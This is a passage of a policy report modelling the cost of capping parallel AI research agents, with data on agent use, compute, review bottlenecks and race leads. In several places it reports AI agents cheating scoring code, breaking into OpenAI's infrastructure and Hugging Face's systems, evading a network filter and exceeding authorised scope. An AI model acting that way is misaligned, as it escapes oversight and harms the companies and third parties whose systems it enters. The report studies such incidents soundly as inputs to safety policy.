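METR's study also does not vary the number of agents. It gave each model one run and tracked how results changed as spending rose. A cap on copies would leave each copy's budget unchanged, or even let it grow. GPT-5.5's curve flattens at the end, which is good evidence that a developer gains little by leaving one agent on one problem for longer, but weaker evidence about starting ten agents at once with different instructions.

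### Duplication

Returns can fall because agents repeat one another's work, because organising them takes effort, or because the remaining problems are harder. These causes have different consequences for a cap, but all can produce the same flattening curve.

AI copies can duplicate each other's work. Suppose a program has 100 equally valuable possible improvements, and each copy has time to work on one. If a coordinator assigns each copy a different improvement, 100 copies cover all of them. If the copies choose at random, they sometimes choose the same one. They overlap more if they have similar preferences and nine in ten of their choices fall on the same ten improvements. The figures below are averages for this invented example.

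| How the copies choose | Found by 100 copies | Found by 10 copies | Share kept after a cut from 100 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns the work | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| At random | 63 | 9.6 | 15% |
| With similar tastes | 19 | 7.1 | 36% |

A developer whose copies duplicate more of each other's work loses less from a cap, since many of the missing copies would have achieved nothing new. The loss grows as the developer gets better at dividing the work. A test that finds heavy duplication among today's agents may therefore underestimate later losses from a cap.

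Duplication occurs within one agent's run as well as between agents. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, and most were combinations of a few settings. Opus 4.8 kept adjusting dozens of settings after it had found its last useful change.

A developer also can't avoid the problem by trying everything. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters and supposes that each could take only two values. There would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far more than anyone could store, let alone test. Somebody has to choose what to try, so the value of extra copies depends on whether they choose well and differently from one another.

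### The cost of coordination

Avoiding duplication requires agents to know what the others are doing, and that takes time. Suppose every copy spends 0.5% of its time following the work of each colleague. Ten copies lose about 5% of their time and 100 copies lose half. Beyond about 100, each additional copy takes up more of the others' time than it contributes, so a cap at that level would cost nothing. (This is again an illustration and not a measurement.)

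A hierarchy of managers and summaries would raise that limit, but Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the limit would still apply. In its example, three or four AI agents make the person directing them much more productive, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. The essay predicts that AI managers will have the same problem soon enough.

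This argument is plausible for human managers, but extending it to AI managers is a guess. An AI manager can work many times faster than a human, and a developer can start more managers as easily as more researchers. Choosing worthwhile tasks may also be less of an obstacle than it was, since Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

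Unlike duplication, coordination overhead can make the whole team slower if there are too many copies. A developer that runs too many could therefore do better under a cap. But developers can see how fast their own teams work, so they would probably correct the mistake themselves, and the cap's benefit would be temporary.

### Problems that become harder

Progress can slow even if the copies never overlap or need to talk, because they solve the easy problems first. Suppose extra copies are fully useful, so λ is 1, and β is also 1. In the time a small team takes to double a program's efficiency, a team ten times as large would make it 11 times as efficient, which is only 3.5 doublings. An observer who compared the number of doublings would infer an exponent of 0.54 and wrongly conclude that the copies were hindering one another.

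The distinction matters because effort spent on duplicated work is permanently wasted, while a developer with fewer copies still has the easier problems left to solve. The larger team in this example makes more progress in the same time, so its remaining problems are harder. If the smaller team later grows to the same size, it will at first improve its program faster than the larger team does.

METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour in the contest's first records and about $2,500 after the nineteenth. Early contributors mostly imported or adapted known techniques, while later ones had to invent more of their own. METR also estimates that an invented change took about eight times as much effort for each 1% gained as an imported one.

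After that jump, the cost hardly changed while contributors halved the training time from three minutes to one and a half. Over this period, β for human researchers was close to zero. METR is surprised by this and doubts it would hold over a wider range. But for the agents, progress on the same software became much harder after they had gained about 1%. The difficulty of a problem depends partly on who is working on it, so a β estimated from human researchers may not apply to AI researchers.

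### Similar minds that are easy to organise

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits. Interconnects argues that adding agents soon stops helping because they all draw on the same range of solutions. METR's test offers some support for this. The contest's maintainer, who reviewed the agents' changes at METR's request, called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered the ideas low in novelty, although about 70% of the changes were good enough to accept.

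The two best models found different improvements, though. Opus 4.8 gave more of the training to a later stage and reduced the amount of earlier text that some of the model's layers can use. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that supplies the training data, which was the change the maintainer liked best, and averaged some of the weights over time. If all their gains had added up, the two together would have made training about 2.5% faster. METR did not run a second copy of either model from the same starting point, so its results don't show how much of this variety came from using two models and how much from having two attempts.

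A cap that counts copies gives developers a reason to use different models for the copies they are allowed. They may also learn to make copies of one model more varied, as Trammell expects, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. But variety helps a large team more. In the invented example above, replacing similar tastes with random choices raises the output of ten copies by about a third and more than triples the output of 100. A rival without a cap would therefore benefit most as developers learn to make their copies think differently.

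The similarity that leads copies of an AI agent to duplicate work also makes them easier to organise. People bring different assumptions to a project and spend much of their meetings discovering them. A copy that receives a colleague's files and notes can continue the work almost as the colleague would have, and can more easily predict what the colleague will do next. Whether similarity raises or lowers λ on balance therefore depends on the task. It probably lowers λ in a search for a new algorithm, where the hard part is having an idea that the others did not have. It probably raises λ in a large engineering project, where the parts are known and have to fit together.

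This suggests that developers could reduce the damage from a cap by keeping enough copies for tasks that divide well, such as rewriting a large body of code, and withdrawing copies first from problems where many were producing nearly the same proposals.

### Trammell's test

Trammell proposes giving the same problem to differently sized groups of AI agents, which would directly measure the benefit of adding agents. With NanoGPT training as the problem, researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat or hinder others' work, and how investment in coordination tools changes that size. Trammell stresses that the design must separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem.

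One way to do that is to compare the time that teams need to reach the same improvement. They then face the same increase in difficulty, and β drops out of the growth equation:

λ = ln(time of small team ÷ time of large team) ÷ ln(size of large team ÷ size of small team)

If ten agents needed ten days to make training 1% faster and 100 agents needed four, λ would be 0.4. If the 100 agents needed one day, it would be 1. (The formula follows from the growth equation, and the numbers are examples.)

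The result would also depend on whether the number of chips grows with the number of agents. A cap on copies leaves a developer's total experiment compute unchanged, so every team should get the same number of chips, whatever its size. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the measured exponent would then be λ multiplied by the labour weight, or about 0.13 with a λ of 0.4 and a labour weight of a third. If each agent instead came with its own chips, a tenfold increase in agents would also increase experiment compute tenfold. The measured exponent would then be 0.4 if experiments duplicate one another as much as researchers do, and higher if they duplicate less. Two tests of the same agents could therefore produce exponents that differ threefold or more, even though both seemed to vary only the number of agents. Running both versions would help researchers separate λ from the labour weight.

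Ho and Whitfill suggest a related experiment: giving human researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much each one discovers. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from that of ability, since the best-funded researchers are often also the best. Ho and Whitfill warn that small experiments may not reveal what works at the scale of a frontier model, and that checking this would take a frontier training run.

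METR's test already provides much of what Trammell's would need, including a starting point, a scoring system and an estimate of human performance. At METR's budget of $10,000 per agent, running teams of one, ten and 100 agents would cost about $1.1 million in total. That is little for a company that spends billions on compute, though repeating the test often enough to get a reliable result would cost several times more.

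Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants will sometimes record an improvement by luck. When METR repeated its measurements, all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. It re-ran each improvement claimed by the other models at least 40 times. A large team would get more lucky results because it makes more attempts, and this would exaggerate the value of adding agents unless the organisers re-tested every winning result.

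Memorization could cause the opposite error by making additional agents look less useful than they are, since a single agent that remembers the answers doesn't need help finding them. In earlier runs, METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 applied later contributors' improvements that it had seen in training. To avoid this, a test would have to start from a record newer than the models' training data, and ideally from code that agents had not already improved. Such code gets harder to find as more contributors use AI, and METR's starting point included at least one record produced by AI.

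Agents also looked for ways to cheat, so METR kept the timer and the scoring code out of their reach. If 100 agents share what they find, one loophole could spoil the whole team's result.

Even a careful test on NanoGPT would probably overstate the value of adding agents in frontier research. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, so a team can learn from hundreds of results in a day, whereas some frontier runs last for months. The test would be better evidence about finding small, measurable gains than about choosing a new direction, and it would cover far fewer copies than a developer might run. Researchers could at least check whether λ stays the same from one agent to ten, ten to 100 and 100 to 1,000. If λ kept falling, a cap on a workforce of hundreds of thousands would lose much value only once it left the developer with a much smaller team.

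## Observations from AI companies on agent use, the price of speed and the pauses of 2026

AI companies already run tens of thousands of agents on their own research, so the value of what those agents achieve limits how much a cap on copies could cost today. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and when to publish it, and have an interest in seeming ahead of their rivals. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to its employees', which could eventually provide an independent check.

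### What the agents do now

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Even counting only Anthropic's main internal platform, that is three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of people working at all frontier AI companies in 2025. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If 30,000 of them ran around the clock, each made about one decision every 80 seconds (our arithmetic), and they probably spent some of that time waiting for programs to finish.

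Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

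Claude leading 26% of the work does not necessarily make research much faster. If that work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the staff would get through their work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from work that Claude and people do together. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

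That finding puts a rough limit on how much a cap could slow research today. If research runs at less than twice the pace people would manage alone, removing every agent would leave more than half the current pace, and a milder cap would leave more. But Anthropic may be comparing its progress with an earlier period, not with what its staff could do now without agents. If ideas have become harder to find since then, agents may be preventing a slowdown, and losing them would slow research more than this limit suggests.

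Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that the fourfold gain the company's staff report for themselves is probably somewhat too high. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not thought the job worth four years of anyone's time, so its value was less than four years' salary.

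OpenAI's figures are similar. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown considerably over that period.

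OpenAI expects research progress to grow more slowly than these measures. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. A cap on copies in 2026 would therefore mostly remove coding, troubleshooting and monitoring work, without changing how research directions are chosen.

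### What a day of agent work costs

The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. For comparison, eight hours of human labour cost $1,200 at the rate METR used for the NanoGPT contest. OpenAI could sell some of the agents' computing to customers instead, so it presumably expects their work to be worth at least the forgone revenue. But customers might not buy that much more at full price, so the forgone revenue could be well below $600 a day for the median researcher.

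These figures also suggest that research agents are much more expensive to run than Chan and colleagues assumed when they estimated that OpenAI could run 20 million researchers. With a tenth of researchers using at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives at least $300 for each day of agent work. Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens a day would cost $15 at the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it released in July. Part of this twentyfold gap is the cost of the text that agents read, which their estimate leaves out. But if agents doing real research need anything like 20 times as much computing, OpenAI could run closer to one million than 20 million, and a cap based on the higher number might not bind at all. (The calculation is ours, and an agent's eight hours may produce more or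 less than a person's.)

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how productive such spending can be when the problem is well suited to agents. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The researchers' week would cost about $12,000 at METR's rate, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for one and a half times the money. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

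### When people cannot keep up

Most research can't be scored automatically, so someone has to decide whether the agents' work is good enough to use. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its agents wrote more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. The best measurements of this problem come from a company that does not build frontier AI.

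*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

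Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and compared developers with coworkers in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI, give estimates of the average gain of about 14% to 18% that are not significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

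The cost of AI rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, grew about 20-fold to $856 per developer, while pull requests grew 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused all of the extra output, output rose with spending to the power of about 0.18. On that curve, cutting spending by 90% would still leave two-thirds of the pull requests. The true exponent could be higher, because some of the new spending replaced another tool whose cost the data omit, or lower, because better models and growing experience also contributed. A pull request is also not a research result. (The exponent is our calculation.)

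The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests a month now go through without any human review.

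If the company had kept its old standard, with people reviewing the same share of pull requests and each reviewer handling no more than before, it could have merged only 1.5 times its original volume. About half of what developers and their agents later produced would have been left waiting for review. A cap that prevented that half would have lost no economic value, because nobody would have had time to approve the work.

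A cap on parallel AI researchers generally loses less value when human review is the bottleneck, because some of the copies it removes would only have added to the review queue. Tightening the cap loses value only once reviewers start running out of work. After that, the least valuable proposals are lost first, provided that reviewers can tell which ones those are.

But the company automated code review, which removed most of the bottleneck. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure at other organisations and a dispute over how to respond. Some developers want people to remain accountable at every step, while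 the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code at all.

AI companies are automating review too. An AI reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. If a cap on AI copies counts reviewers, a developer has to choose between using copies to write code and using them to check it. A developer in a hurry might cut the reviewers first, in which case the cap would reduce oversight. A rule meant to keep research under control should probably exempt copies that only check other copies' work.

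Choosing what to do next may remain a bottleneck for longer. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest what to do instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. As long as people still make better decisions at their best moments, additional copies are useful only to the extent that people can direct them. A cap would lose more economic value as that changes.

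### How companies divide their computing power

The most useful number for estimating the cost of a cap at a real company would be the share of research computing power that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on this share and found none. They cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. The estimate describes a period before coding agents used much computing power, and it does not separate the computing used to run agents from that used to run experiments.

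The missing share matters because a company's division of its chips, like its research budget, shows what it thinks the copies are worth. The table gives our calculations of the pace of progress that remains if a cap removes 90% of the copies and the freed chips stand idle. We again assume that copies and experiments contribute to progress in proportion to their chips, and that a 1% rise in experiment compute raises progress by two-thirds of a percent.

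| Share of research computing that runs AI researchers | Retained share of research pace |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 60% |

The loss therefore ranges from almost nothing to a large amount, depending on a share that every AI company could look up. OpenAI has published only how fast the share grew. In July it reported a 100-fold increase in six months, which means the share was at most 1% in January, since it cannot exceed 100% now. A January share of 0.01% would have grown to 1% by July, the top row of the table, and 0.25% would have grown to 25%, the bottom row.

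Such rapid growth also means the table may understate the loss. A company that keeps moving chips to its agents probably thinks another chip is worth more there than in experiments. But the growth may also reflect researchers trying out a new tool, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) cautions that measures of adoption do not by themselves measure research progress. Over the same six months, token use by OpenAI's internal agents grew only 22-fold. If both figures describe the same agents, and total research computing did not shrink, each token came to use at least four and a half times as much computing power, an increase that a cap on tokens would not have limited.

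Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out. According to The Business Times, Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. On these figures, cutting AI-run research by nine-tenths would leave 10% of it, or about 21% if safety work were exempt. The exemption would also give developers a reason to relabel work that serves both purposes as safety work.

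Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The survey could also ask about having half as many agents.

### What buyers pay for speed

If some developers pay extra to run the same model faster, the price could show how much they value speed compared with running more copies. For time-sensitive work, OpenAI sells priority processing through its API and a fast mode in Codex, its coding tool. Its July announcement mentions both but gives no price or speed.

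A list price becomes informative when a buyer has a fixed budget. Suppose a fast mode runs twice as fast and charges twice as much per token. Each fast copy then costs four times as much per hour, so the buyer can afford a quarter as many. With a parallelization exponent of 0.4, the fast copies do 15% more effective work in total. With an exponent of 0.7, they do 24% less. For a mode that multiplies speed by s and the price per token by p, the faster copies are the better purchase when:

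λ < ln s ÷ (ln s + ln p)

At double speed, the threshold for λ is 0.63 if each token costs 1.5 times as much, 0.5 if it costs twice as much, and a third if it costs four times as much. These prices are examples, and the formula follows from the model of effective labour used throughout. A company that bought double-speed copies for fully automated research at four times the usual price per token would be acting as though its λ were below a third. It should also expect to lose relatively little from a cap on copies.

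Today's buyers usually have a simpler motive: a person is waiting. If an agent's task costs $10 and takes an hour, paying $20 to finish it in half the time saves $75 of an engineer's time at METR's rate. The purchase makes sense even if the agent's work is no more valuable for arriving sooner, as long as the engineer has nothing else to do. This motive doesn't apply when no one is waiting. Willingness to pay for speed therefore shows that delays are expensive for some customers, but not that speed would accelerate research by the same factor, especially when experiments take longer than the thinking between them.

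List prices also include a profit margin and may reflect a shortage of chips. A developer that runs its own models bears only the cost of the hardware and the revenue lost by turning customers away. The number of parallel copies it gives up to run one copy faster could therefore differ a good deal from what its public prices imply.

OpenAI also sells speed through the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has four agents work on a task in parallel and combine their results. This takes less time but uses more tokens. The setting raised the model's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests the exploitation of software flaws. The improvement in time is harder to judge, because OpenAI simulated its figures using its fast API speeds but its regular prices. If a cap on parallel copies counts each agent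 separately, a developer would have to give up three other copies for every task it ran this way. If the cap counts only the agent that the user starts, the developer could avoid it by letting that agent start any number of others.

How much a developer with a cap on parallel copies could recover by switching to a better model depends on which model it was using. GPT-5.6 Terra costs half as much per token as Sol and scores 56.3% on OpenAI's combined index of AI research tasks, against 57.9% for Sol. Terra scores higher than Sol on one of those tasks, NanoGPT. A capped developer that replaced Terra copies with Sol copies would pay twice as much per token and gain little on these tests. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol but scores only 41.9%, so a developer that had been running many Luna copies could recover more of its loss by switching.

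### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also restricted their own research this year. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This was part of the same incident in which the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, although some workloads stayed paused for longer.

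On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its unreleased model Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysed workloads, and that the total allocation fell by about 2%.

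OpenAI concludes that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will be used for other research. The same would probably happen under a cap on copies, so estimates that treat the freed chips as idle are too pessimistic. But how the chips were used does not show how useful the replacement work was. Training older models might have taught researchers nearly as much as the work it replaced, or it might only have kept expensive hardware busy. OpenAI gives no estimate of the research or revenue it lost. It later said that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

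Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises. The pause stopped some kinds of training but did not limit how many agents could work on the rest.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved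 the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This second pause comes closest to a cap on copies. Research agents need tools to edit files and start experiments, so a ban on tool use prevents a company from using its best models as research agents but does not limit copies of weaker ones. The loss depends on how much worse the next-best model is. The score on OpenAI's index of research tasks rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so falling back one generation could be a serious setback. A cap on copies would instead let a developer keep using its best model, but with fewer copies.

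The loss also depends on how long a restriction lasts. A two-week pause delays the affected work by about two weeks, plus the time teams need to adjust, though researchers can use the interval to plan experiments or repair their tools. A permanent cap that slows research by only 10% loses more than five weeks of progress in its first year. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra does not measure the value of research labour either, because a larger workforce would not have made the model safe to release on the planned date unless it had solved the safety problem.

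The companies' willingness to pause suggests that they expected pausing to cost less than the harm from another escape, including damage to their reputation. This sets only a very loose upper limit on the cost, since nobody knows how large they thought that harm would be. OpenAI could provide a better estimate by comparing teams that lost access to Astra in August with teams that had not been using it. It already tracks how many experiments each researcher runs and how often agents complete their tasks.

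## What a cap would cost a developer in a race

A developer that slows its research loses its position only if a rival overtakes it. The cost of a cap therefore depends on how far ahead the developer is, how fast its rivals work and whether they accept the same cap.

### How long a four-month lead lasts

Suppose a developer has just automated its AI research and leads its closest rival by the amount of progress human researchers alone would make in four months. Without a cap, its research would run at five times the human-only pace. A cap on copies would limit it to twice the human-only pace, a retained share of 40%. These numbers and the rivals' speeds below are illustrative.

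If the rival has also automated its research and has no cap, it makes five months of progress every month while the capped developer makes two. The lead shrinks by three months each month:

4 ÷ (5 − 2) = 1.3 months

The capped developer has more time if the rival still depends on human researchers and works at 1.5 times the human-only pace. The rival must make four months of progress before it can automate, which takes 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67 months. In that time the capped developer makes 2 × 2.67 = 5.33 months of progress, so its lead grows from 4 months to 5.33. The rival then speeds up to five times the human-only pace and gains 5 − 2 = 3 months of progress on the capped developer each month, so it closes the gap in 5.33 ÷ 3 = 1.78 months. The lead lasts about 4.4 months in total.

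This calculation reduces to a short formula for a rival that has yet to automate:

duration of the lead = months until the rival automates ÷ (1 − retained share)

The developer's lead grows at first even with the cap, but the cap has already shortened it by eight months before the rival starts to catch up. Without the cap, the developer would be 13.3 months ahead when the rival automated, and would stay that far ahead.

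If both companies have automated and work under the same cap, both move at twice the human-only pace, and the lead stays at four months of human-only progress. The rival then needs two months to reach the leader's present position, compared with 24 days at five times the human-only pace. A shared cap can therefore give the leader more time to sell its best model before anyone matches it.

The table repeats the calculation for milder caps.

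| Pace under the cap | Retained share | Lead lasts against an automated, uncapped rival | Lead lasts against a rival that has yet to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 60% | 2 months | 6.7 months |
| 4 | 80% | 4 months | 13.3 months |
| 4.5 | 90% | 8 months | 26.7 months |

These paces stay constant, which makes the cap look less harmful than it would be if better software made the uncapped rival faster every month. The rival's pace before automation would probably rise too. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, noted in August 2026 that surveys of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The group estimates that the excess over 1 doubles about every five months. If the rival's research pace rose that way from 1.5, the lead would last 4.2 months instead of 4.4. The result depends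 much more on what happens after the rival automates.

### How large real leads are

Four months is a realistic lead over developers of open models, which anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding that these models trail the best closed models by that much. But a leading company's closest rivals are usually other companies with closed models, and they are less than four months behind.

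The top position on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can change hands quickly. OpenAI's o1 held it for 104 days from December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then beat o1 by 2.0 points and stayed on top for 16 days, until OpenAI's o3 beat it by 2.4. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each of these margins equals about two months of progress, though both are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. With a two-month lead, the capped developer in the example would fall behind in 20 days if its rival were automated and uncapped, and in 2.2 months if its rival had yet to automate.

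Release dates are an imperfect guide to who is ahead in research. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the lead that matters for automated research is the lead in internal models. A developer deciding whether it can accept a cap can't see that lead, and neither can its rivals.

The gap between countries is larger than the gap between companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven. A government that capped every American developer would therefore start with a larger lead than a company that capped only itself.

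### From lost progress to lost revenue

Revenue has risen along with capability. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so Anthropic's revenue grew close to tenfold for every 15 points. OpenAI's revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, or about 3.3-fold for every 15 points.

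These two rates give a rough estimate of how much revenue growth a developer loses when its models improve more slowly. If its models gain 10 points in a year instead of 15, its revenue grows 4.6-fold (10 to the power of 10/15) instead of tenfold at Anthropic's rate. At OpenAI's rate, it grows 2.2-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

A cap would have to be severe to cause a loss of 5 points out of 15. If software accounts for half of the progress, as Davidson assumed in his speed-up calculator, and the rest comes from more chips, the cap would have to cut software progress by two-thirds. A cap that kept 74% of the pace of software research, one of the results from the simple models, would cause a loss of about 2 points. The table shows first-year revenue for a developer that starts with annualised revenue of $10 billion. We calculated all the figures ourselves.

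| Index points gained in the year | First-year revenue at Anthropic's rate | First-year revenue at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (no cap) | $39 billion | $19 billion |
| 13 | $32 billion | $18 billion |
| 10 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

The revenue gap opens gradually, so the percentage loss is smaller over the whole year than at its end. At Anthropic's rate, the developer that gained only 10 points earns 39% less over the year, but its annualised revenue is 54% lower by the end, and it starts the following year from that lower level.

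But the relation between revenue and the index is only a correlation, and the true effect of slower research could be much smaller or larger. Both have risen steadily, and any two quantities that rise steadily will seem to move together. Over the same period, the companies bought more chips to serve customers, hired sales staff and released products such as coding agents, all of which may also have raised revenue. Customers also needed time to learn what the models could do, so part of this year's revenue probably comes from year-old capabilities. The threefold difference between Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's shows that revenue also depends a good deal on something besides the frontier's progress.

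The correlation also doesn't show whether customers pay for a good model or for one that is better than the alternatives. If they mostly want the best model available, a developer that falls behind could lose customers even while its own models improve. A cap on every developer would then barely change how customers divide their spending. If customers instead pay for what a model can do, slower progress reduces revenue even when every company slows equally. Releases delayed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as those delayed after this year's safety incidents, could provide evidence. An analyst could compare spending by the delayed company's customers with spending by similar customers of its rivals.

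### Is research where the value lies?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not research. They expect growth to come mainly from the scale of the AI workforce rather than from scientific breakthroughs. If so, a chip that answers customers' requests may be worth more than one that runs an AI researcher, and a cap that moves chips from research to customers might cost the developer little.

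Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities supports this view. If faster research mainly made models better at speeding up training, and not at accounting or logistics, a cap would hold back progress that most customers would not have noticed.

The main reply is that AI research determines when broad automation becomes possible. A better algorithm contributes little to the economy by itself, but it may lead sooner to a model that can do a large part of all office work. The argument for broad automation then makes a cap look more expensive, because the more that automation is worth, the more each month of delay costs. If automation would eventually be worth $1 trillion a year, a three-month delay would cost about $250 billion, even if nobody ever paid for the research itself.

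How much a cap matters on this view depends on what is holding back broad automation. If it requires better models, slowing AI research delays it. If the models are already good enough for most uses, and businesses still have to reorganise their work or buy more chips and robots, the delay could be close to zero. The effect also depends on which work is automated first. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. If ordinary jobs were automated first, developers would already be earning most of the money when a cap on AI researchers began to constrain them.

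Both sides could be right about different periods. In the first year of a cap, a developer's income would depend mostly on how well it sold the models it already had. Over several years, the quality of new models would matter more.

### Selling the freed chips

Suppose a developer's research copies use a tenth as many chips as its paying customers, and a cap removes 90% of the copies. The freed chips would let the developer sell 9% more. At unchanged prices, the developer in the revenue table would recover the following amounts.

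| Index points gained in the year | Revenue lost and recovered at Anthropic's rate | Revenue lost and recovered at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $7 billion lost, $2.9 billion recovered | $1.8 billion lost, $1.6 billion recovered |
| 10 | $15 billion lost, $2.1 billion recovered | $4 billion lost, $1.4 billion recovered |

At OpenAI's rate, income from the freed chips covers nearly all of the milder cap's cost in the first year. It covers much less if revenue depends strongly on progress, and even less in later years as the capability gap widens. These figures also depend on the assumed tenth.

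The assumption that prices stay the same is the more doubtful one when every developer is under a cap. The market can probably absorb 9% more sales from one company, but if all of them sell 9% more at once, prices fall and part of the benefit goes to customers. A government should count that benefit in full, although developers would record it as a loss.

### Discoveries that leak

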